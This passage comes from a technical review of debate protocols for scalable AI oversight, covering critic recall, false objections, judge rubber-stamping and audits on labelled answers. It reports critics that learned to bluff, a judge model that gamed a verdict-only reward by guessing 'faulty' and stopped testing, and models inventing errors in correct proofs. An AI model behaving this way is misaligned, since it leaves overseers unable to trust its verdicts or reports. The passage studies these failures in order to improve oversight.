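| The final verdicts are reliable | The rewards were noisy and only weakly related to correctness |

In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, even though it had access to the passage. The problems also made each other worse. A subclaim that has little to do with the question is hard to judge, so the verdicts become noisier, the estimator learns less from them, and the prover has no consistent errors to exploit.

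Guan and Hou conclude that an honest equilibrium can exist in theory even when ordinary training can't reach it, and they argue that scale alone doesn't explain the failure. The first point is reasonable, especially since the soundness proof gives no usable training method. Their evidence for the second is weak. The smallest model trained for at most 100 rounds, enough for about 20 prover updates. The 8-billion-parameter model took four days to complete 120 rounds. A prover that can't write relevant subclaims at the start and hardly changes during training can't show how a competent prover would respond to the incentives.

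The estimator's failure is more informative in one respect, because the estimator learned directly from verdicts on its subclaims. Those verdicts are a clearer signal than the protocol would provide, yet the estimator still didn't improve reliably. This suggests that the models were too weak for the reading task or that the subclaims were too confused for anyone to assess.

The experiment also didn't test obfuscation, because the debates were shallow and none contained an error that the researchers had deliberately hidden. Guan and Hou recommend making the final verdicts reliable first, then collecting coherent subclaims, then training the estimator on its own. They recommend training the two models against each other and testing them on hidden flaws only after those steps.

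### Measuring how fragile an argument is

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, replaced the estimator's probabilities with a calculation. Their protocol handles the same class of problems but is simpler:

1. The proposer splits its claim into subclaims and says which are true and which are false. An agreed rule must turn these values into the answer the proposer gave, or the proposer loses.
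2. The critic calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to mistakes in the subclaims. If the sensitivity is above a fixed limit, the proposer loses.
3. Otherwise the critic picks one subclaim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation, and the process repeats for that subclaim.
4. After d rounds, a human judges the one claim that is left. The proposer wins if the human agrees with it.

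The measure is called fractional block sensitivity. Each subclaim gets a weight tᵢ of zero or more, chosen so that every set of subclaims whose errors would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest possible total weight of all the subclaims, and it equals the stability number ρ.

When 66 of the 99 studies support the conclusion, at least 17 of those 66 must be mistaken to remove the majority. A weight of 1/17 for each is therefore enough, and the weights total 66/17, or about 3.9. When 50 studies support it, a mistake in any one of them overturns the conclusion, so each needs a weight of 1 and the total is 50. If the limit is 4, the first argument passes and the second loses immediately.

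The critic then picks subclaim i with probability tᵢ/ρ. If the proposer's answer is wrong, some of the values it gave must be wrong, and correcting them would overturn its conclusion. The subclaims with wrong values therefore have a total weight of at least 1, so the critic has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking one of them. In the first example, the critic has at least a 17/66 chance, or about 26%, of picking a flawed study without knowing anything about the studies.

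Over d rounds, the chance of following the error all the way down is at least 1/ρᵈ. With a limit of ρ = 4 and three rounds, this is 1 in 64. Repeating the debate 191 times gives a 95% chance that at least one run ends at a false claim for the human to reject. If each claim has 99 subclaims, checking everything would mean judging 99³ (about 970,000) claims.

This guarantee holds for each individual question, while the guarantee of prover-estimator debate holds on average over many questions. A run that catches the proposer also produces a chain of false claims, from the original answer to the claim the human rejected, which shows where the argument fails.

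Li and colleagues call honest play a dominant strategy for both sides, meaning it is best whatever the other side does. An honest proposer always wins if it can find a robust enough argument and knows the answer to every subclaim. Against a wrong answer, a critic that follows the rule and repeats the debate often enough is almost certain to win, however the proposer arranges its lies. In a single run, though, a critic that knew where the error was could do better by going straight to it. In the earlier protocol, the best estimator depends on how the prover plays, so training has to keep adjusting one to the other. Li and colleagues expect training to be more stable when each side has one strategy that is always good.

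The new rules also leave the critic almost no way to make a spurious objection. It can say that an argument is too sensitive, which anyone can verify by repeating the calculation, or it can pick a subclaim, but it never says that a step is wrong. The critic will lose against a correct and robust argument, however it words its case.

This depends on the human being right about the final claim, which the theory assumes. Suppose people wrongly reject 1% of true claims, independently each time. Over 191 runs, an honest proposer would have about an 85% chance of losing at least once, so a single loss can't be enough to reject its answer. A critic trained to win might also ignore the random rule and choose claims that people tend to misjudge. Having a trusted program make the random choice would prevent this, since the calculation requires no judgment about which subclaims are true.

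### What the judge still has to supply

Block-sensitivity debate requires a rule for combining the answers to subclaims into an answer to the main question. For the studies, the rule is a majority vote. For a proof, every step must hold. All parties have to agree on the rule before the debate starts, and people must be able to check that a particular set of subclaims fits it. Prover-estimator debate needs such a rule too. Many practical questions lack one. Whether a research plan is sound may depend on its cost, the quality of its data and the chance that someone else finishes first, and nobody may be able to say in advance how much each factor counts.

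Neither protocol needs to know how people reach their judgments on the final claims. They treat human judgment as a black box that takes a question and returns an answer. Li and colleagues prove that this limits what any such protocol can achieve. If every level of an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ and the final questions are all different, a judge who is to be wrong with probability at most e needs at least

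(1 − 2e) × ρᵈ

human answers. For the 1,000-step argument and an error rate of 5%, that is 900 answers. This holds even if the judge sees the whole argument and has an honest critic to help. To do better, a protocol would have to use something about how human judgment works, as if it could read the code behind it, which Li and colleagues consider implausible. They leave open whether a weaker kind of information might be enough.

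Removing the critic doesn't avoid the limit. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) designed ways for a judge to question a single model with no opponent. In one method, the judge can spot-check the human answers if changing a small fraction of them wouldn't change the conclusion. If the conclusion depends on every answer, the judge has to check them all. Chen, Kalai and Xi suggest making arguments more robust by rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer. That corrects occasional slips but not a mistake that most people make.

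When an argument depends on every step being correct, making the steps easier to check may help more than sampling them more cleverly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write the mathematical parts of an argument in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify each step, and debate only the parts that rest on uncertain evidence. The computer could then check all of even a 1,000-step proof.

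Barnes also raises the possibility that some long arguments follow the debaters' own understanding of the subject, so the debaters would quickly notice which part contained an error if there was one. For example, a mathematician can often tell at a glance that a proposed lemma is false, but nobody can see whether a range of numbers contains a factor of RSA-2048 just by looking at it. A protocol that could distinguish arguments whose errors debaters would notice from those whose errors they wouldn't would let a judge trust some long and fragile arguments without checking every step. Barnes hopes for such a protocol but doesn't say how to build one.

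## Reading a verdict as evidence of truth

A judge that can't check a whole argument can still learn something from whether the critic objects to it. How much depends on how often the critic objects to wrong answers and how often to correct ones.

### The evidence in an objection or a concession

Let p be the probability that an answer is correct before the critic speaks. Let r be the probability that the critic objects if the answer is wrong, and f the probability that it objects if the answer is correct. By Bayes' rule,

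P(correct | concession) = p(1 − f) / [p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − r)],

P(correct | objection) = pf / [pf + (1 − p)r].

As an illustration, take 1,000 invented answers, 70% of them correct, and a critic that objects to 60% of the wrong answers and 10% of the correct ones:

| | Critic objects | Critic concedes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 70 | 630 | 700 |
| Wrong answers | 180 | 120 | 300 |
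| Share correct | 28% | 84% | 70% |

Now suppose that training teaches the critic to object to 60% of the correct answers as well. It objects to 420 correct answers and 180 wrong ones, so 70% of the answers it attacks are correct. It concedes on 280 correct answers and 120 wrong ones, which is also 70% correct. The critic's position therefore gives the judge no evidence about whether an answer is correct.

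An objection also becomes weaker evidence of an error as the proposer improves. If 90% of answers are correct and the critic still objects to 60% of wrong answers and 10% of correct ones, then 60% of its objections are false alarms, even though the critic has not become less honest.

A concession can be weak evidence even if the critic never makes a false objection. In that case f is zero and r is the critic's recall. Starting from 70%, the chance that an answer is correct after a concession is:

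| Critic recall | Chance that the answer is correct |
|---|---|
| 0% | 70% |
| 9% | 72% |
| 60% | 85% |
| 90% | 96% |

A critic's recall depends on the kind of error. It is close to zero for obfuscated arguments, so a concession to one is almost no evidence that the answer is correct, even if the critic catches most ordinary mistakes. Critics also miss errors they share with the proposer. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes AI agents for research in economic theory, gives the example of a flawed lemma that both accept.

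These formulas consider only whether the critic objects. A judge that can check the objection itself may learn more. Suppose a critic objects to every answer but has a valid objection to only 60% of the wrong ones, and the judge confirms every valid objection and dismisses the rest. An answer with no confirmed objection is then 85% likely to be correct, the same as when an honest critic with 60% recall concedes. The critic's refusal to concede does no harm here, but only because the judge makes no mistakes about objections.

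### How often critics find a counterexample

In early 2025, critics were poor at finding counterexamples. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) introduced REFUTE, a benchmark of 324 faulty programs in which a model has to find an input that makes each program fail. The best models succeeded on fewer than 9%, although they could solve up to about 48% of the same problems from scratch. At that success rate, a critic's concession raises a judge's confidence that the answer is correct from 70% to about 72%.

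Those figures are out of date. *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that could run the program under attack and revise its test inputs. The targets were programs that had passed one set of tests but failed the official ones. The agent broke 64.83% of them with DeepSeek V3.2 and 51.40% with GPT-5-Mini. Without step-by-step reasoning, DeepSeek V3.2's success rate dropped to 23.76%.

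The newest results are from *Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026). Across two benchmarks of competition programs, Claude Opus 4.8 found a valid failing input for 75.69% of the faulty programs without running any code, and the best model tested did so for 81.51%. Among programs that had passed the standard tests until another user found a failing input, Opus found one for 67.06%. The three studies used different programs, so the increase from 9% to about 80% is not an exact measure of progress. If a critic with 76% recall made no false objections, its concession would raise the chance that an answer is correct from 70% to about 91%.

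Critics with high recall still make false objections. The harder part of the USACO-Judge benchmark contains 630 programs, a third of them correct. Opus broke 87.61% of the faulty programs, which gives about 58 right verdicts per 100 programs. Its verdicts were right on 82.38% of all the programs, so at most about 24 in every 100 were correct programs that it accepted. Since about 33 in every 100 were correct, Opus rejected at least about 28% of the correct programs.

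Deng and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Arbiter, to judge programs and find failing inputs. They compared a version that paid no special penalty for accepting a faulty program with one that did. The last row follows from the other figures:

| On the harder part of USACO-Judge | No penalty | Penalty of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs that it accepts | 76.67% | 62.86% |
| Accepted programs that are correct | 77.78% | 80.98% |
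| Rejected programs that are correct | about 12% | about 17% |

The penalty made an acceptance slightly more trustworthy, but the false rejection rate rose from 23% to 37%, and a rejection became weaker evidence of a fault. The team used no penalty in the final model.

Results in mathematics are less encouraging. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) took theorems from undergraduate algebra and analysis, removed one assumption from each to make it false, and asked models for a counterexample. Six commercial models from the DeepSeek and Gemini families succeeded on 42% to 58% of 201 test claims.

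Some models also often object to correct proofs. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 called all 247 correct proofs wrong and invented an error each time. GPT-5.2 did the same for 12% of them. If a model objects to every correct proof (f is 100%), its objection can't lower the chance that a proof is correct, however specific it sounds.

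### What a critic adds to the judge

A critic's recall matters to the supervisor only if it improves the judge's verdicts. Elasky and colleagues measured whether it did in debates between untrained models. After the critic declared its position, each side gave two speeches. The two sides wrote at the same time in each round, so neither could see the speech the other was writing.

In three of the preprint's five pairings, the judge's macro-F1 was 14.0, 14.0 and 15.7 percentage points higher with debate than with consultancy. In the other two, the differences were +1.4 and −0.2 points, which could easily be chance. The gain for the larger Qwen models on programming problems was 14.0 points with the main prompt but 7.3 with a simpler one.

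The June 2026 version of Elasky and colleagues' post adds three mathematics pairings and reports a gain in five of the eight. The table gives macro-F1, and the last column shows how much debate improved balanced accuracy over consultancy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct answers that the judge accepts and the share of wrong answers that it rejects.

| Task | Debaters and judge | Debate | Consultancy | Solution only | Balanced accuracy, points |
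|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3 Flash | 0.906 | 0.766 | 0.719 | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.773 | 0.615 | 0.621 | +13.1 |
| Programs | Qwen3.5-122B, 35B | 0.833 | 0.692 | 0.661 | +14.3 |
| Programs | gpt-oss-120B, 20B | 0.791 | 0.777 | 0.789 | +1.1 |
| Programs | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.739 | 0.741 | 0.729 | −0.7 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, 35B | 0.690 | 0.535 | 0.641 | +6.3 |
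| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, 20B | 0.746 | 0.682 | 0.750 | +5.8 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.575 | 0.541 | 0.625 | +2.3 |

The puzzle rows rest on about 120 questions each, the mathematics rows on 721 to 745, and the programming rows on 975 to 988.

"Solution only" means that the judge saw the proposer's answer without any speeches. In mathematics, the gpt-oss judge did as well with the bare solution as with a debate, and the smallest judge did better with it. Consultancy had made these judges worse, because a model arguing for its own answer persuaded them to accept mistakes. Much of debate's advantage in mathematics therefore comes from avoiding this effect. For the three pairings with large gains in the preprint, debate beat the bare solution by at least 15 points, so the critic clearly helped in those cases.

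A commenter on the post objected that a judge can score higher on macro-F1 by dividing its verdicts more evenly, even if it is only guessing. Elasky and colleagues replied with the balanced accuracies, where guessing scores 50% however the guesses are divided. All five gains remained, but those in mathematics shrank. For the larger Qwen models, a gain of 15.5 points in macro-F1 became 6.3 in balanced accuracy and 2.5 in plain accuracy. Balanced accuracy also shows how useful the verdicts would be in training. The difference between P(accept | correct) and P(accept | wrong) sets the direction of learning, and balanced accuracy rises half as much as this difference does. A 14-point improvement in balanced accuracy therefore means the difference has grown by about 0.28.

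Rebuttals made almost no difference. Removing them changed macro-F1 by at most 2 points in seven pairings and raised it by 5 in the eighth. This is consistent with the DeepMind result in which a rebuttal helped a weakened judge, because the DeepMind critic had learned to bluff and the critics here had not.

Elasky and colleagues attribute the difference between pairings to the two conditions mentioned earlier, whether the critic classifies answers better than the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. In the two pairings without a gain, critic and judge classified about equally well, and the judge checked the answer far less often once a critic had spoken. Because both conditions failed in the same pairings, these results can't show whether one alone would be enough. They call this explanation a hypothesis because it rests on five pairings. The mathematics results complicate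 it, since the gpt-oss pair gained nothing over consultancy on programs but did gain on mathematics.

In the June post, Elasky and colleagues also conclude that the successful judges were probably often "rubber stamping" the critic's position, although their instructions told them to verify the solution themselves. For the larger Qwen models, which had one of the large gains, the judge's recall (the share of answers it labels correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Part of this gap exists because critics tend to be wrong on harder questions.

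If the judge copies the critic's opinion, its verdict is roughly as reliable as that opinion. That is fine while the critic is honest and better informed than the judge. But once training rewards the critic for getting answers rejected, the judge will reject more correct answers too.

In all these pairings, the critic and judge came from the same model family, so they may miss the same errors. Adding more judges may not help much. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of automated verifiers, cites a finding that nine frontier models acting as judges provide only about as much information as two independent votes, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

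### Human judges and model judges

Debate was originally proposed with human judges, and people may use a debate differently from models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested both on the same material. The study used ten scientific and technological developments that few people know about, such as mirror life, and ten pairs of statements about each, with one true and one false statement in every pair. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the two statements, with three turns each and at most 100 words per turn. Judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate. About half of the judges began with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

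In debate, human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In consultancy, where one model defended a statement assigned to it, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be chance. The study's 507 human participants were spread over five experiments, and the debate percentages match 38 and then 53 people out of 92. The debate group also started 10 points below the consultancy group, which gave it more room to improve, and finished about 9 points above it.

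Model judges had mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.85% to 90.40%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Most other settings showed no comparable gain. Both of these models were far more accurate after the debate than the people were, although the title suggests a human advantage. The models answered most questions correctly before the debate, so it could fix fewer errors and overturn more correct answers than it could for people.

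A human verdict from this experiment is weak evidence. With two statements and no other information, a verdict that is right 57.6% of the time raises the chance that the chosen statement is true from 50% to 57.6%. Combining people's verdicts by weighted voting raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. No method of combining model judges significantly improved their accuracy, which fits the finding that models repeat each other's mistakes. Carro and colleagues also asked some people about a related statement that the debate had not covered. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

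Human judges are also open to the kinds of rhetoric that trained critics use. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, generated 68 dialogues about four detective stories. In each, one model accused the true culprit and another accused an innocent suspect, using only facts from the story. Four dialogues were plain versions. In the other 64, the researchers rewrote the arguments and rebuttals of one side to use one of four devices:

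- anchoring, which relies on the first piece of information having too much influence
- logical fallacies
- professional-sounding jargon
- greater length

The study used each device equally often for the first and second speaker. The culprit's accuser spoke first in two of the four stories and second in the other two. Each of 369 participants read one dialogue and said who they thought the culprit was. On average, the devices shifted choices toward the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for individual devices ranged from about 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant, so the study can't show which devices work.

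The 8.6 points may be more than ordinary rhetoric would achieve. Before recruiting anyone, the researchers tried each rewritten dialogue on six language models and kept it only if at least one model changed its choice toward the rewritten side and none changed away from it. But training a critic also selects for what persuades the judge, over thousands of debates, so a trained critic could have a larger effect.

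A shift of this size changes how reliable a verdict is as evidence. In the earlier example of 100 invented answers, the judge accepted 80% of correct answers and 25% of wrong ones. If the critic's rhetoric lowered both figures by 8.6 percentage points, the share of rejected answers that were correct would rise from 29% to 34%. Acceptances would become slightly more reliable because the accepted answers would have survived a more persuasive attack, and the share of them that were correct would rise from 83% to 87%.

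### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

A judge can reject a wrong answer without finding what is wrong with it. For example, the judge reached the right verdict on the faulty tree program even though the critic had officially endorsed it. This does no harm on a single answer, but it matters when a supervisor uses a judge's record to predict how the judge will do on harder answers.

Suppose a judge finds the true error in 40% of wrong answers. It also reports a nonexistent error in half of all answers, right or wrong, independently of whether it finds a real one. It then rejects 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 70% of wrong answers and 50% of correct ones. If a stronger proposer makes subtler mistakes and the judge finds only 10% of them, it still rejects 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 55% of wrong answers. The share of errors it finds has fallen by three-quarters, but the share of wrong answers it rejects has fallen by only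 15 percentage points. Because it still rejects 50% of correct answers, its verdicts now barely distinguish them from wrong ones.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) created the five *FindTheFlaws* datasets to help detect this. They point out that most experiments on supervising AI check only whether a judge's yes-or-no decision is right. The datasets cover medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban, and include solutions in which experts have identified specific errors. A model gets one score for labelling solutions as correct or flawed, and another for naming the error the experts found in a flawed solution.

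One part of the programming data is especially relevant to critics because it contains only arguments that label a program correctly but misdescribe its errors. The model has to explain what is wrong with each argument. A judge that compared only verdicts would approve all of them. Recchia and colleagues use a language model to decide whether a named error matches the experts' description, so the error score depends partly on that model's judgment.

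Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, ran into this problem with olympiad proofs. When strictly instructed to check every step, most models accepted almost no flawed proofs, but they also rejected many correct ones. The researchers could not tell from the verdicts whether the models had found the flaws or were just rejecting nearly everything. They therefore had another model, GPT-5 Mini, use a correct solution to describe the error in each of 140 flawed proofs, and compared these descriptions with the judge's objections. With their harshest prompt, "Extreme Skeptic", the judge found the described error in 108 of the 140 proofs. The researchers checked only 15 of the descriptions by hand, so the count is approximate.

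Together, twelve prompts found all but three of the errors, but some also made the judge reject up to 37.3% of correct proofs. A second search lowered both kinds of mistake by producing twelve checks and passing a proof if at least eight approved it. A supervisor can therefore use harsh checks without accepting every objection, provided it uses both correct and flawed proofs to set the threshold.

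Rewarding a model only for its verdicts can also train it to stop looking for errors. When Deng and colleagues tried this with their program judge, 85% of the training programs were faulty, so guessing "faulty" was usually correct. The model's reward rose while its accuracy on a separate set stayed between 56% and 58%. It also went from running about five tests per program to fewer than one. In the final version, a correct rejection earned at most 0.25 without a working counterexample, and the counterexample itself earned 0.75.

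### An audit on labelled answers

A developer can test how reliable the verdicts are by running the whole debate on answers whose correctness is already known. The set must include correct answers because, as Deng and colleagues point out, a model that rejects everything gets every verdict right on a set of only faulty programs.

Experiments by Zouak and colleagues show how badly results on false claims alone can mislead. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters to imitate counterexamples to false claims. Its success on new false claims rose from 30% to 35%, which could be chance. But under the same style of prompt, the share of 347 true theorems it recognised as true fell from 27% to zero. When asked directly whether each theorem was true, the model called 70% of them false, compared with 2.6% before training.

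They then continued training by reinforcement learning, still using only false claims, with two different rewards. The first gave credit for a working counterexample and treated a readable failed attempt the same as declining to answer. The model trained with it recognised 66% of the true theorems. The second also gave partial credit to failed attempts that met some of the conditions, and the model trained with it recognised 33%. On false claims, the two models succeeded about equally often, at 46% and 49%, so testing without true theorems would have given no reason to prefer the first.

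For each debate in the audit, the developer needs to know whether the answer is correct, where the error is if there is one, what the critic said, and what the judge did. Four measurements follow:

| Measurement | How to obtain it | What should cause concern |
|---|---|---|
| False rejection rate | Share of correct answers that the judge rejects | It rises during training |
| Objections to correct answers | Share of correct answers that the critic attacks | It approaches the share for wrong answers |
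| Critic recall | Share of wrong answers that draw a valid objection | It falls while the total number of objections stays high |
| Judge checking | The judge's accuracy when the critic is right and when it is wrong | The judge follows the critic in both cases |

Whether the judge checks the critic's claims is the hardest thing to measure, because critics tend to be wrong on hard questions, where judges do worse anyway. A developer can control for difficulty by changing the critic's speech while keeping the answer fixed. The judge sees the same correct answer once with a concession and once with a false objection, and the same wrong answer once with a valid objection and once with an unjustified concession. A judge that checks will usually reach the same verdict both times for each answer. It also helps to read the judge's explanation to see whether it recalculated the disputed step or only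 repeated the critic's claim, and to compare the error it names with the known one.

The developer should repeat the audit throughout training with the current critic and the current proposer. In the Qwen experiments, false rejections rose as the critic trained, so an audit before training would have given false reassurance. A fixed set of answers makes the results comparable over time, and a smaller fresh set from the current proposer shows whether its errors have become harder to find. Neither set should influence the rewards, or the models could learn to do well on the audit alone.

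Small sets of correct answers miss gradual changes in the false rejection rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 15%, a developer needs about 680 correct answers for each measurement, if the two samples are independent. Using the same answers for both measurements requires fewer answers.

With current values of r and f, and an estimate of how many of the proposer's answers are correct, the developer can recalculate how likely an answer is to be correct after an objection or a concession. The same calculation works for verdicts if r and f are the rates of the judge's rejections instead of the critic's objections. The developer should do this separately for easy and hard questions, because the debates that most need a judge are about questions harder than any in the labelled set. If the rates already get worse as the labelled questions get harder, the average will overstate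 how reliable a verdict is on questions harder still.
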